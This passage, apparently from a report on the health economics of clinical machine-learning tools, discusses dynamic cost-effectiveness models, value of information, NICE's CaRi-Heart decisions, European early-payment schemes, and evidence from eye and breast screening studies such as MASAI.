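A static model keeps accuracy, uptake and price the same every year, while a dynamic model lets them change. Economists disagree about whether static models overestimate or underestimate benefits. El Arab and Al Moosa (2025), in *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence*, reviewed 19 studies and concluded that static models may overestimate benefits because they don't capture how AI systems learn. That reason supports the opposite conclusion, because a model that holds accuracy fixed leaves out some of the benefit of a tool that improves with use. Economists who think static models underestimate benefits usually make this argument, but it too is based only on accuracy, and uptake and price can also change.

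The invented example shows how much each change matters over ten years, without discounting. In the table, better accuracy means the share of deteriorating patients the tool flags rises evenly from 80% to 90% by the fifth year. A cheaper licence means the £100,000 yearly fee falls by 10% a year.

| What changes | Total cost | QALYs | ICER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (static model) | £2.40 million | 200 | £12,000 |
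| Slow uptake | £2.40 million | 150 | £16,000 |
| Slow uptake, better accuracy | £2.40 million | 167 | £14,400 |
| Slow uptake, cheaper licence | £2.05 million | 150 | £13,700 |
| Slow uptake, better accuracy, cheaper licence | £2.05 million | 167 | £12,300 |

The tool looks more cost-effective in the static model than in any of the dynamic ones, even the one in which both accuracy and price improve. El Arab and Al Moosa may well be right that static models overstate benefits, but the reason here is that uptake is slow, not that the static model leaves out learning. If clinicians used the tool fully from the start, better accuracy alone would lower the ICER to about £11,000, and the static model would understate the tool's cost-effectiveness.

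Accuracy also has less room to improve than uptake. A tool that already flags 80% of the patients it should can increase the number it correctly flags by at most a quarter, whereas uptake can start at zero. Reducing false alarms might achieve more, if clinicians then responded to a larger share of flags. Without maintenance, a tool's accuracy is liable to fall over time.

There is little evidence yet that tools improve simply by being used. Elvidge, Hawksworth and colleagues (2024), in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards for Interventions That Use Artificial Intelligence*, drew up a checklist that asks economists to explain how they measured and modelled any learning. They wrote that nobody had observed a health tool becoming more effective by learning from data over time, and none of the nine published evaluations they tested the checklist on reported it. They therefore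 want economists to state how often the supplier updates a tool and whether the price includes the updates. An evaluation that assumes accuracy improves each year but includes only the price of the first version leaves out the cost of the improvement.

*Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology, points out that updates can also quickly make an evaluation out of date. By the time a hospital reads a favourable result, the version tested may no longer be on sale. The result can still be useful, but the hospital needs evidence that the new version is at least as good.

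### What published dynamic models assume

El Arab and Al Moosa count 12 of their 19 studies as dynamic or semi-dynamic, but most of the 12 don't seem to model changes in the AI's performance. Ten are Markov models, according to the review's *Supplementary Table 1. Summary of Studies Categorized by Modeling Approach*. These models track changes in patients' health, as any Markov model does, including one for a hip replacement. The 12 also include the lung screening evaluation, which assumes constant accuracy. Elsewhere in the review, El Arab and Al Moosa say that most of the models use fixed probabilities that don't reflect changes in the AI's performance.

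Sarkar, Drovandi and Reddy (2026), in *Bayesian Analysis of AI-Driven Cost Savings in UK and Australian Health Care*, built a model that really is dynamic. It estimates yearly savings in radiology, clinical and administrative workflow, and staff scheduling:

yearly saving = health spending × sector's share × share of activity using AI × reduction in cost × (1 − risk of failure)

The total for 2024 is $949 million in the UK and $737 million in Australia. For later years, Sarkar and colleagues assume that uptake follows an S-shaped curve up to a limit of 35%, that AI's effect on costs grows by 3% a year, and that the risk of failure falls by 5% a year. The UK total for 2024 to 2030 is $10.1 billion. Seven years at the 2024 level would come to $6.6 billion, so about a third of the total comes from assumed growth, part of which is inflation of 4% a year.

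By 2030, these small yearly rates make the effect on costs 19% larger. In UK staff scheduling, the risk of failure falls from 46% to 34%, so 66% of projects succeed instead of 54%. Together the two changes raise the yearly saving by nearly half, even without any growth in uptake. The 3% and 5% rates are assumptions about learning and were not measured in hospitals.

Sarkar and colleagues also count delay as failure in one of the model's inputs. For UK radiology, they take a failure rate of 35% from the chest imaging programme, because 23 of the 66 trusts had not started using their tools by June 2025. Some of those trusts may have started since. The same method would have given a failure rate of 64% seven months earlier. It also counts every trust that had started as a success, although using a tool does not guarantee that a trust saves money.

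The model leaves out the costs of licences, integration and training, and it doesn't estimate QALYs, so it can't show whether the tools are worth buying. It gives a rough idea of how quickly savings might grow if its assumptions hold.

Other modellers assume much faster growth. *Economic, ethical, and regulatory dimensions of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a ten-year model by Khanna and colleagues in which the diagnostic time that AI saves rises from 3.3 hours a day to 15.2. That is growth of about 18% a year, whereas at 3% a year, 3.3 hours would become 4.3. The two rates are not strictly comparable, since wider use could explain some of the growth in time saved, but a gap this large can determine the result. A dynamic model is more realistic than a static one only if there is evidence for the changes it assumes. Without that evidence, the static model at least has fewer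 assumptions that could be too optimistic.

### When it pays to wait

A hospital that is unsure about a tool can wait to decide. Waiting is valuable when the start-up cost can't be recovered, because the hospital can still buy a good tool later without risking that money on a bad one now.

Suppose the invented tool may either follow the schedule above or stay at 25% of its full effect from the second year on. If it follows the schedule, its net monetary benefit over ten years is £600,000. If it stays at 25%, the group notices in the third year and switches it off at the end of that year. By then the group has spent £1 million on 10 QALYs, a loss of £800,000. Alternatively, the group can wait two years, see how the tool does in a similar hospital, and buy it only if it works there. That leaves eight years of use in the ten-year period, with a net monetary benefit of £200,000.

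| Chance that the tool works | Expected benefit of buying now | Expected benefit of waiting two years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −£100,000 | £100,000 |
| 60% | £40,000 | £120,000 |
| 70% | £180,000 | £140,000 |
| 80% | £320,000 | £160,000 |

At a 60% chance of success, waiting is worth three times as much as buying now, even though buying now has a positive expected net monetary benefit and would be justified under the usual rule. The group should buy now only if the chance of success is above two-thirds, or above 50% if it could get the £400,000 back from a tool that failed. A supplier confident in its product could therefore win hesitant buyers by bearing the set-up cost itself, and might do better that way than by cutting the yearly fee.

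However, if the tool works, waiting loses patients 40 QALYs over the ten years. The other hospital's experience may also be a poor guide, since uptake depends so much on local staff. Most of the cost is for installation and staff rather than computing, so falling prices are a weaker reason to wait than they seem.

If every hospital waits for another to go first, nobody learns anything, which is a good argument for publicly funding early use on a large scale. The EDITH trial of AI in UK breast screening will cover nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites for £11 million, according to *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection*. That is about £16 per woman for evidence that every screening centre in the country can use.

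### Buying in stages, with a rule for stopping

Hospitals can also limit their risk by adopting a tool in stages. Seven trusts in Greater Manchester ran a chest X-ray tool in shadow mode, where it analysed real scans without affecting care. The researchers used 1,282 past cancer cases and 13,802 new X-rays to decide which of the tool's 124 possible findings should move a patient up the queue. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that the researchers' preferred setting caught 96% of the cancers with a specificity of about 79%.

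This stage answered a question that would have been risky to test on real patients. It also showed that about a fifth of patients without cancer would be moved up the queue. It could not show whether patients would be diagnosed sooner, and in the UCLH trial they were not. Passing one stage can justify funding the next, but it doesn't prove that the tool works.

Before launch, the hospital should write a rule for when to stop using the tool. The invented group can base its rule on the share of flags that clinicians act on. When the tool reaches full effect, they act on half. If nothing else changes, the tool covers its £200,000 running cost when they act on a quarter, which gives 10 QALYs a year. The group gets about 2,350 flags a year, so it can measure this share accurately, but it would struggle to tell whether the tool had helped 10 patients or 20. It could agree to switch the tool off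 at the end of the third year if clinicians act on fewer than a quarter of the flags and the share is no longer rising.

Applying the same rule after two years would be a mistake, because by then clinicians act on about one flag in eight whether the tool is on schedule or stuck. The rule also needs an occasional check of patients' records, because staff who know about the target could meet it by acting on flags they would otherwise have rightly ignored.

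Stopping saves only the costs the group can still avoid. If the £100,000-a-year licence runs for five years without a break clause, a group that switches off a stuck tool after three still pays £200,000 for software it doesn't use. If the tool has a 30% chance of getting stuck, the right to cancel after three years would be worth about £60,000 to the group when it signs the contract.

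## How health agencies decide when the evidence is thin

When a hospital signs a contract for a machine-learning tool, nobody knows exactly how much the tool will improve patients' health, what it will finally cost or how staff will respond. An agency such as NICE faces the same uncertainties when it decides for every hospital in the country. Economists can work out which uncertainties matter and how much it is worth paying to resolve them.

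### Changing one number at a time

Sensitivity analysis means recalculating a result with different inputs. (It has nothing to do with a tool's sensitivity.) The simplest version changes one input and holds the rest fixed. Here it is for the invented tool over five years, with full effect from the first day and no discounting:

| Input | Original value | Range tried | Net monetary benefit at £20,000 per QALY |
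|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up cost | £400,000 | £300,000 to £600,000 | £700,000 to £400,000 |
| Yearly running cost | £200,000 | £150,000 to £250,000 | £850,000 to £350,000 |
| Health gained | 100 QALYs | 40 to 100 QALYs | −£600,000 to £600,000 |

Only the health gain can make this purchase a mistake, so paying consultants to refine the cost estimates would not change the decision. The result also depends on the ranges tested, which the analyst chooses. A supplier who tested only 90 to 110 QALYs would find the tool worth buying in every case.

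### Changing everything at once

In a probabilistic analysis, the economist gives each uncertain input a range of values and specifies how likely each value is. A computer draws a value for every input, calculates the costs and QALYs, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs with a net monetary benefit above zero is the probability that the tool is cost-effective.

This probability reflects only the uncertainties that the economist put into the model. At £700 per scan, the 95% confidence interval for CaRi-Heart's extra lifetime cost runs from £680 to £705, according to NICE. That is very narrow for a 30-year forecast. The interval assumes a fixed price, though the three prices tested differ by up to £400, and it can't account for doctors who would have prescribed the statin anyway.

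A health service that buys many such tools will do better by judging each on its average net benefit than on whether it is more than 50% likely to be cost-effective. Suppose the invented tool had a 40% chance of adding 115 QALYs, for a net benefit of £900,000, and a 60% chance of adding 50, for a loss of £400,000. It would probably be a poor buy, but its average net benefit would be £120,000.

### What the answer is worth

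Now suppose the tool is equally likely to add 100 QALYs or 40. At £20,000 per QALY, the group would either gain £600,000 or lose £600,000, so the average gain from buying is zero. If the group could learn the true figure first, it would buy the tool only if it added 100 QALYs. It would then gain £600,000 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average gain of £300,000.

Economists call this £300,000 the expected value of perfect information:

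value of perfect information = average net benefit of choosing after learning the truth − average net benefit of the best choice now

No study of this tool can be worth more than that to the group. The figure depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold per QALY | Net benefit with 100 QALYs | Net benefit with 40 QALYs | Average | Value of knowing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £13,000 | −£100,000 | −£880,000 | −£490,000 | £0 |
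| £20,000 | £600,000 | −£600,000 | £0 | £300,000 |
| £25,000 | £1,100,000 | −£400,000 | £350,000 | £200,000 |
| £35,000 | £2,100,000 | £0 | £1,050,000 | £0 |

At £13,000 the group should refuse the tool whatever the health gain, and at £35,000 it would lose nothing by buying. The group still knows no more about the health gain in either case, but knowing it wouldn't change the decision.

The same method shows which fact to investigate. If the total cost is also uncertain, and equally likely to be £1.2 million or £1.6 million, then learning the cost alone is worth £100,000 and learning the health gain alone is worth £300,000. Learning both is still worth only £300,000, because once the group knows the health gain, neither cost would change its decision.

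Real studies can be wrong. If a study is right 80% of the time, a favourable result raises the average benefit of buying to £360,000, and the group gets such a result half the time. This makes the study worth £180,000 before its cost, so one hospital group shouldn't pay £500,000 for it. But 50 similar groups facing the same choice would gain £9 million between them, which is a good reason for a national body to pay for the research.

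Learning whether the tool is the poor one is also worth less after the purchase. If the group buys the tool at once and finds out after three years that it is the poor one, the tool will have been producing health worth £160,000 a year for a running cost of £200,000. Switching it off for the last two years saves £80,000. The discovery is therefore worth £40,000 on average, compared with £300,000 before the purchase, because most of the loss came from the start-up cost, which the group can't get back.

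If the supplier instead charged a flat £280,000 a year for everything, with no commitment beyond the current year, the same discovery would be worth £120,000. An agency that wants hospitals to use a tool while researchers study it should therefore prefer one that hospitals can stop using at little cost.

### Four answers NICE can give

NICE created early value assessment for promising technologies that might meet a national need but don't yet have much evidence behind them. It has since moved these assessments into its HealthTech guidance, which covers devices, diagnostics and digital products. The practical difference between its answers is in what hospitals may buy and who has to pay:

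| NICE's answer | State of the evidence | What hospitals may do | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | a plausible benefit, with large gaps | use the tool in studies | not from the budget for ordinary care |
| Early use | promising, with gaps that data from use could fill | use it for a limited time, usually three years | hospitals may pay from ordinary budgets |
| Routine use | enough on health effects and costs | use it with no time limit | hospitals may pay, but don't have to |
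| Recommendation through the National HealthTech Access Programme | a full technology appraisal | offer it to eligible patients | the NHS has to pay |

A decision on home rehabilitation for heart patients shows how much depends on whether NICE recommends a product conditionally or asks for more research first. According to NICE's *Seven digital platforms supporting at home cardiac rehab given conditional recommendations* (2025), hospitals can use the seven products, which are not necessarily ML tools, for three years while more data is collected. In its summer draft, NICE (2025) had listed one of them, made by Pumping Marvellous, among products that needed more research before the NHS could fund them. The final guidance in December allowed the NHS to fund it.

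Early use provides evidence from ordinary care, but it can also make good evidence harder to get. If every hospital adopts a tool at once, researchers have no comparable group of patients treated without it. Hospitals could avoid this by starting to use the tool in random order, as the practitioners in the UW Health scribe trial did. Otherwise the three years may produce plenty of data on how often clinicians use the tool but little on whether it makes patients healthier.

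### CaRi-Heart in 2023

NICE published *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in suspected coronary artery disease* on 9 March 2023. The committee accepted that the tool probably improved predictions of cardiac death. But the evidence was a study of 3,912 people in a German dataset that compared CaRi-Heart with a risk model UK doctors don't use, so the committee couldn't tell how much the tool would add to British practice.

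It was also unclear how doctors should act on the result. There was good evidence for starting statins or raising the dose in patients at lower risk. For those at high risk, the company suggested anti-inflammatory drugs such as colchicine, which was neither licensed nor recommended in the UK for this purpose.

The company had not set an NHS price for CaRi-Heart. Based on the list price and the number of eligible patients, NICE thought the tool could cost the NHS a substantial amount if hospitals used it while researchers were still assessing its value. NICE judged that value unclear and restricted the tool to research.

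The decision was defensible, even though the tool later looked like very good value. Without a price or an agreed treatment, an economist could not have calculated an ICER, and national spending would have begun before anyone knew what benefit it would bring. Still, if the later model is right, patients scanned in the meantime lost a good deal of health.

The committee asked for four kinds of evidence. By November 2025, when NICE reviewed the case, the company had made some progress on all of them:

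| What the committee wanted to know | What NICE had by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Whether patients' health improves | no direct evidence, but a model combining the tool's predictions with statin trials |
| Whether doctors' decisions change | a survey in four NHS trusts, with changes for 45% of 744 patients |
| What the tool costs the NHS | the same model, run at three prices |
| How well it predicts risk in UK patients, including women, ethnic minorities and people without visible artery disease | a UK cohort of 3,393, plus confidential results by demographic group |

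The model was acceptable because the committee had agreed in advance to accept linked evidence, in which researchers connect separate studies of prediction, treatment and outcome. The committee would have preferred a study that followed patients long enough to see fewer heart attacks or deaths, but it recognised that this might be difficult (NICE). The company could provide linked evidence within a few years, but this left the link from prediction to better health untested.

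About 8 of the 45 percentage points in the survey result should also be discounted, because they came from patients already on the maximum dose of statins, whose doctors proposed treatments that NICE does not recommend for them. The results for different demographic groups are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the tool predicts as well for women or ethnic minorities as for everyone else.

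### From the review to the recommendation

The reassessment took nine months from its final scope in March 2026. Coreva Scientific, the external assessment group, reviewed the evidence so that the committee wouldn't depend on the company's own analysis. NICE scheduled a committee meeting for August, a consultation on the draft from 15 September to 5 October, and a second meeting for 14 October. It published its guidance on 2 December, as planned, almost four years after the first decision.

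Faisal (2026) reports in *NHS Approves AI That Predicts Heart Attacks a Decade in Advance* that the recommendation allows hospitals to use CaRi-Heart routinely for people whose scan shows no obstructive disease, meaning no seriously narrowed artery. For people with obstructive disease, hospitals can use it for three years while researchers collect more evidence.

There are good economic reasons to treat the two groups differently. In the UK cohort, the tool appeared to overestimate risk in patients with obstructive disease. Doctors also already have strong grounds for prescribing statins to these patients, so the report is less likely to lead to a useful change. In its manual, NICE asks assessors to look for such subgroups, in which a technology may be more or less effective or better or worse value (NICE).

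The economic case rested on the 2024 model, which estimated ICERs of £1,371 to £3,244 per QALY at £300 to £700 per scan. At £700, the ICER also stayed well below £20,000 when the tool was limited to people without obstructive disease. In 2023 the committee had also asked for data on installation and training. These costs matter for a hospital's budget but could hardly change the verdict, because with a gain of 0.21 QALY they would have to add about £3,500 per patient to bring the ICER to £20,000.

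When a tool's ICER is low, NICE's cost-effectiveness test does little to limit the price. About 300,000 people a year in England have the scan that CaRi-Heart analyses, according to Oxford BRC. Analysing all of the scans would cost £90 million a year at £300 each and £210 million at £700. CaRi-Heart passes the test easily at either price, so someone other than NICE has to negotiate over the £120 million difference.

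The published forecast of the effect on NHS budgets is much smaller because it assumes slow uptake. At £700 a scan, the forecast rises from £2.8 million in the first year, when hospitals use the tool for 2% of patients, to £30.2 million in the fifth, when they use it for 20%. The five-year total is about £76 million. These figures imply roughly 200,000 eligible scans a year. If 300,000 scans were eligible, the analyses alone would cost £42 million in the fifth year.

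### Doubts that survive the recommendation

The evidence on prediction has become stronger. Faisal reports that a study of 19,110 patients, followed for a median of 6.7 years, validated the approach in November 2026. This evidence helps doctors identify who is at risk, but it does not show whether giving doctors the report helps patients live longer.

Faisal also repeats a claim that the tool could prevent around 7,740 cardiac deaths in England every year. The figure seems to come from multiplying the 129 fewer deaths per 5,000 patients in the model by 300,000 scans. But those 129 deaths are spread over 30 years, so 7,740 is the number of deaths that doctors might eventually prevent among one year's patients, if all of them had the analysis and the model is right. The NHS would have to use the tool on every scan for decades before it could prevent close to that many deaths in a single year.

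Further research can still be worthwhile after a favourable decision. Suppose, for illustration, a 10% chance that the true gain is 0.02 QALY instead of 0.21. At £20,000 per QALY, that gain is worth £400, but the tool adds £693 in costs. The NHS would then lose £293 per patient, or £88 million a year if it used the tool on every scan. Avoiding a 10% chance of that loss is worth almost £9 million for each year of full use.

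A large trial could probably show whether using CaRi-Heart reduces heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and cardiac deaths. If 8% of patients have one of these events within three years, CaRi-Heart changes statin treatment for 37% of patients, and the change cuts their risk by a fifth, the overall rate would fall from 8% to about 7.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 64,000 patients, roughly a fifth of the people scanned in England in a year. Doctors would see the CaRi-Heart reports for only half of these patients. Researchers could follow both groups through hospital and death records.

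Such a trial is harder to run once the tool is in routine use, because doctors may object to withholding a report that NICE has recommended. The best time to run one may be while hospitals are still introducing the tool, when most patients wouldn't have had it anyway.

### Echocardiography and prostate scans

On 19 May 2026, NICE published guidance on the early use of AI to analyse echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) when diagnosing and monitoring heart failure. It asked for more research on four tools, as it had for CaRi-Heart in 2023.

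Part of the difference from CaRi-Heart in 2026 may be that an economist can more easily link CaRi-Heart's output to better health. It produces a risk estimate that doctors didn't have, and large trials show what statins do for people at different levels of risk. An echocardiography tool mostly takes measurements that trained staff already take. Faster measurements help patients only if the clinic then sees people sooner and earlier treatment improves their health. If the tool is more accurate, someone has to show that the added accuracy changes treatment.

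Prostate cancer tools have been better received. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) reports that NICE's committee recommended five of them in draft guidance to help radiology services find the disease earlier. These tools help radiologists with scans, so they are separate from the pathology software that NICE is putting through the National HealthTech Access Programme. Draft recommendations can change, as Pumping Marvellous found.

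Finding cancers earlier does not necessarily increase QALYs, because of overdiagnosis and false alarms. But recommending five tools, unlike the CaRi-Heart decision, lets hospitals make suppliers compete if the tools are about equally good. The price should then end up well below the highest price that the health gain would justify.

### Paying provisionally in Germany and France

Germany goes further than England by requiring statutory health insurers to pay for some digital products before their makers have proved that they work. Since 2020, companies have been able to ask the federal medicines and devices agency to list a health app provisionally for a year, which can be extended. The company has to show that the app is safe, give some reason to expect a benefit and present a plan for a study. Once the app is listed, doctors can prescribe it. If the study fails to show a benefit, the agency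 removes the app from the list.

Under the German rule, payment ends unless the company produces evidence. A hospital in England that installs a tool for early use may well keep using it unless somebody decides to stop. The German rule is probably better at getting studies finished, but it also encourages companies to choose an outcome that can change within a year.

German insurers usually pay more for a tool before there is good evidence of its benefit than afterwards, which is the wrong way round. The company largely sets its own price for the first year, then negotiates a lasting price with the insurers, which has usually been much lower. For the invented tool, with an even chance of 100 or 40 QALYs, the average gain is worth £14 per admission and everything except the licence costs £9. The highest justified licence price is therefore £5 before the evidence arrives, rising to £11 if the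 evidence is good. If the evidence is bad, the group should not take the tool even for free, because the other costs would exceed the value of the gain.

France's early-payment scheme, which began in 2023, avoids this problem by paying a flat rate set by the government. It covers digital treatments and remote monitoring. Payment lasts a year, during which the company has to apply for permanent reimbursement.

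Neither the German nor the French scheme would help a hospital buy CaRi-Heart. The German scheme covers only apps that patients use, alone or with a clinician, which excludes software that only doctors use. The French scheme excludes software that only helps with diagnosis. Both countries have found a way to pay early for products that are easy to stop using, such as an app that a patient can delete. A tool connected to a hospital's records is much harder to remove.

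### Does a new version need a new assessment?

Four years passed between decisions on CaRi-Heart, and a supplier can change its software several times in that period. NICE's standard policy is to review guidance if new evidence is likely to change the recommendations (NICE). A new version alone doesn't meet that condition, and a supplier has more reason to submit evidence of improvement than evidence of decline.

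Repeating the whole assessment for every update would be wasteful. An update matters if it could make the tool no longer cost-effective, and that risk varies widely between tools. At £700 a scan, CaRi-Heart needs only about a sixth of its modelled gain to meet a threshold of £20,000. A slightly less accurate version would still meet the threshold, and the company could test it in days on stored scans from patients whose outcomes are known.

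The invented tool can lose less of its benefit before it stops being worth buying. If it adds 100 QALYs now, that point comes at 70. Sensitivity would have to drop from 80% to 56% to cause this on its own. But the same loss occurs if clinicians act on 35% of flags instead of 50%, which an update could bring about by changing how the alert looks or how often it appears. An agency can't detect this loss from stored records, because it depends on how clinicians respond on the ward. For a tool of this kind, an agency should worry more about changes to the alert than about changes to the model behind it.

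A full assessment makes sense when the supplier raises the price, offers the tool for different patients or wants it to replace a clinician who used to check its output, because each of these alters the agency's original comparison. For smaller updates, the agency could set a minimum accuracy in its guidance and require the supplier to publish the accuracy of each version.

### Removing a tool that hospitals already use

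A hospital that has already paid a tool's start-up cost can't recover it, so the tool can be worth keeping even when evidence shows that it is not worth buying. If the invented tool turns out to add 12 QALYs a year, NICE should advise new hospitals not to buy it and hospitals that already have it to keep using it, because a single recommendation would be wrong for one of the two groups.

If the tool gains fewer than 10 QALYs a year, its benefits are worth less than its running cost, and a hospital should stop using it unless the contract is nearly over or removal is expensive. With a gain of 8 QALYs, continuing loses £40,000 a year. If disconnecting the tool and retraining staff cost £50,000, the hospital should remove it when two years remain on the contract, since keeping it would lose £80,000, but not when only one year remains.

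Withdrawing a tool is often hard because the hospital has changed how it works. It may have left a radiology post unfilled because software was reading some of the scans, and it can't restore the old service in a week. Patients and staff may also resist. A doctor may remember a patient whom an alert saved, but not the patients who lost care because the money went to the tool. Agencies can make withdrawal easier by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger it, and hospitals can help by refusing contracts that run longer than the period for collecting evidence.

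CaRi-Heart should be one of the easier tools to withdraw. If the three years of evidence on people with obstructive disease are disappointing, hospitals can stop sending it those patients' scans and keep using it for everyone else. With per-scan pricing, they would stop paying for those patients the same day.

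## What economic studies have found in screening, imaging and hospital care

Agencies such as NICE have ruled on only a few ML tools, but economists have evaluated many more. Much of their work concerns screening, where software reads images that a health service already pays people to read. Economists have less evidence for evaluating hospital warning tools, because the benefit depends on what staff do after a warning.

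### Diabetic eye screening with and without a human check

Screening services for diabetic eye disease photograph each patient's retina, and a human grader decides who needs to see a specialist. An ML tool can make this decision alone, or it can clear normal photographs and pass suspicious ones to the grader.

Xie and colleagues compared both arrangements with human grading in Singapore's national programme, counting one year of costs to the health system. Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues (2025), in *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, give the specificity and cost of each. The needless referrals in this table are an illustration, which assumes that 100 of every 1,000 people screened need a specialist:

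| Who grades the photographs | Specificity | Needless referrals per 1,000 people | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 99.2% | 7 | $77 |
| AI alone | 81.8% | 164 | $66 |
| AI, with a human check of suspicious photographs | 99.6% | 4 | $62 |

AI alone costs $11 less per person than human grading, and adding a human check saves another $4. The check probably saves money because graders rule out about 160 needless referrals per 1,000 people, and a specialist appointment costs far more than a second look at a photograph. It would save less if the software produced fewer false positives. Xie and colleagues assumed the same sensitivity, 89.9%, for all three arrangements, so they compared only cost. The software misses about one in ten patients who have the disease, and the human check can't catch them because graders don't see their photographs.

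Software saves less on labour where graders earn little. In Thailand, a middle-income country, Srisubat and colleagues estimated that screening costs $1 a person with ARDA, a system from Google, and $1.70 with human graders. Their model followed patients for life and found ARDA cost-effective. Accuracy probably mattered more than the saving of 70 cents a person, since ARDA finds 95% of cases in the model and human graders find 73.7%.

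Lin and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in Shanghai about a Chinese tool, EyeWisdom. It costs $9.60 per person, compared with $10.10 for retinal experts who grade the photographs remotely. But they assumed that the tool finds only 80.5% of cases and that the experts never make a mistake, and the 50-cent saving can't make up for that difference. Li and colleagues evaluated the same software in Changzhi, using a sensitivity of 90.8% for the tool and 96% for ophthalmologists, and found it cost-effective.

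The most accurate setting isn't always the most cost-effective. In a Chinese model by Wang and colleagues, the most cost-effective version finds 96.9% of cases with a specificity of 80.3%, while the version they rate as most accurate finds 93.3% with a specificity of 87.7%. Finding more cases can justify the extra false alarms because a missed case can end in blindness, while a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary appointment.

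Patients seem more likely to attend a follow-up appointment after AI screening, according to *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, perhaps because they can get the result before they go home. Most of the 18 evaluations that Leigh and colleagues reviewed leave out this possible advantage. In an evaluation of low-income patients in the United States, Fuller and colleagues used follow-up rates of 54.9% after AI screening and 11.5% after ordinary screening. At the lower rate, only about one in nine patients with disease would see a specialist, even if the grader made no errors.

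### What the MASAI trial found

The evidence on breast screening is stronger because it includes a large randomised trial of the software. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram for cancer risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

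Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, added the interval cancers, which come to light after a clear mammogram and before the next one is due:

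| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| of which in situ | 68 | 45 |
| Interval cancers (from the published rates) | about 82 | about 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened, and false alarms were about as common in both groups. There were also 12% fewer interval cancers, but this difference could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

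In the MASAI trial, the AI group had about 420 cancers in two years and the control group about 355, counting both those found at screening and those found between screenings. Random assignment should have given the groups nearly the same number of women with cancer, so most of the 65 extra cases are probably either cancers that would otherwise have been found after the two years or cases of overdiagnosis. Overdiagnosis is a particular concern with in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, because some never would. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, the type that treatment is more likely to help.

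The reduction in workload is easier to value. AI saved about 0.92 readings per woman. A Swedish hospital that uses the same software puts the cost of a reading at €2.70 and the licence at €1.90 per mammogram. At those prices, the readings avoided are worth about €2.50 per woman, so the screening service saves roughly 60 cents per woman after paying for the licence. The time saved may matter more than the money, because radiologists are scarce. At the hospital's usual rate of 29 readings an hour, the trial saved about 1,670 hours, or roughly one radiologist's working year.

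### Does AI make breast screening cheaper?

Whether AI saves money overall depends mainly on what happens to the additional women found to have cancer and on how many human readers the software replaces. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* (Lyth, Gialias and colleagues, 2025) modelled the Swedish approach using early results from the MASAI trial. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) applied to the UK the results of ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, in which software and two radiologists read the same mammograms.

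Two further evaluations had no trial of this kind behind them. For Singapore, Goh, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, took the software's accuracy from validation studies. Andersen, Kunst and Richman, in *Long-Term Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Screening*, used published accuracy figures for the United States. All four studies follow women for life or for 50 years. Per 1,000 women, they report these differences from the usual way of reading:

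| Evaluation | How the service uses AI | Extra cost | Extra QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyth and colleagues, Sweden | AI sorts mammograms, and two radiologists read only 30% of them | −€59,320 | 10.8 |
| Hill and Roadevin, UK | AI replaces one of two readers | −£31,070 | 0.19 |
| Hill and Roadevin, UK | AI replaces both readers | −£159,550 | 0.09 |
| Hill and Roadevin, UK | AI joins two readers | £72,790 | 0.23 |
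| Goh and colleagues, Singapore | AI replaces one of two readers | −S$31,600 | 1.6 |
| Goh and colleagues, Singapore | AI replaces both readers | S$135,000 | 7.2 |
| Andersen and colleagues, US | AI joins the usual reading | $936,430 | 3.1 |

In the Swedish model, AI software costs about as much as the radiologists' time it saves, so the overall saving comes from elsewhere. AI removes one €2.70 reading from 70% of mammograms, which saves an average of €1.89 per mammogram, and the licence costs €1.90. Over a lifetime of screening, reading costs for 1,000 women fall by €20,703, while the software costs €20,840. Lyth and colleagues list no cost for installation or upkeep, so the actual cost of screening would probably rise.

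The whole saving comes from cheaper cancer treatment, and it depends on Lyth and colleagues' strong assumption that the total number of cancers is fixed, so every extra cancer AI finds at screening means one fewer interval cancer. This roughly halves the number of interval cancers in their model. In MASAI's final results, AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers.

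If the benefit shrank in proportion, the saving would fall from about €59,000 per 1,000 women to about €15,000, and the gain from 10.8 QALYs to fewer than 3. That estimate excludes any benefit from catching cancers that would have surfaced after the trial's two years, but it also excludes overdiagnosis. Treating an in situ cancer costs about €12,650 in the model, so slightly more than one unnecessary treatment per 1,000 women would cancel the remaining saving. MASAI found 0.43 extra in situ cancers per 1,000 women in a single round, and the Swedish programme invites women to about 17 rounds.

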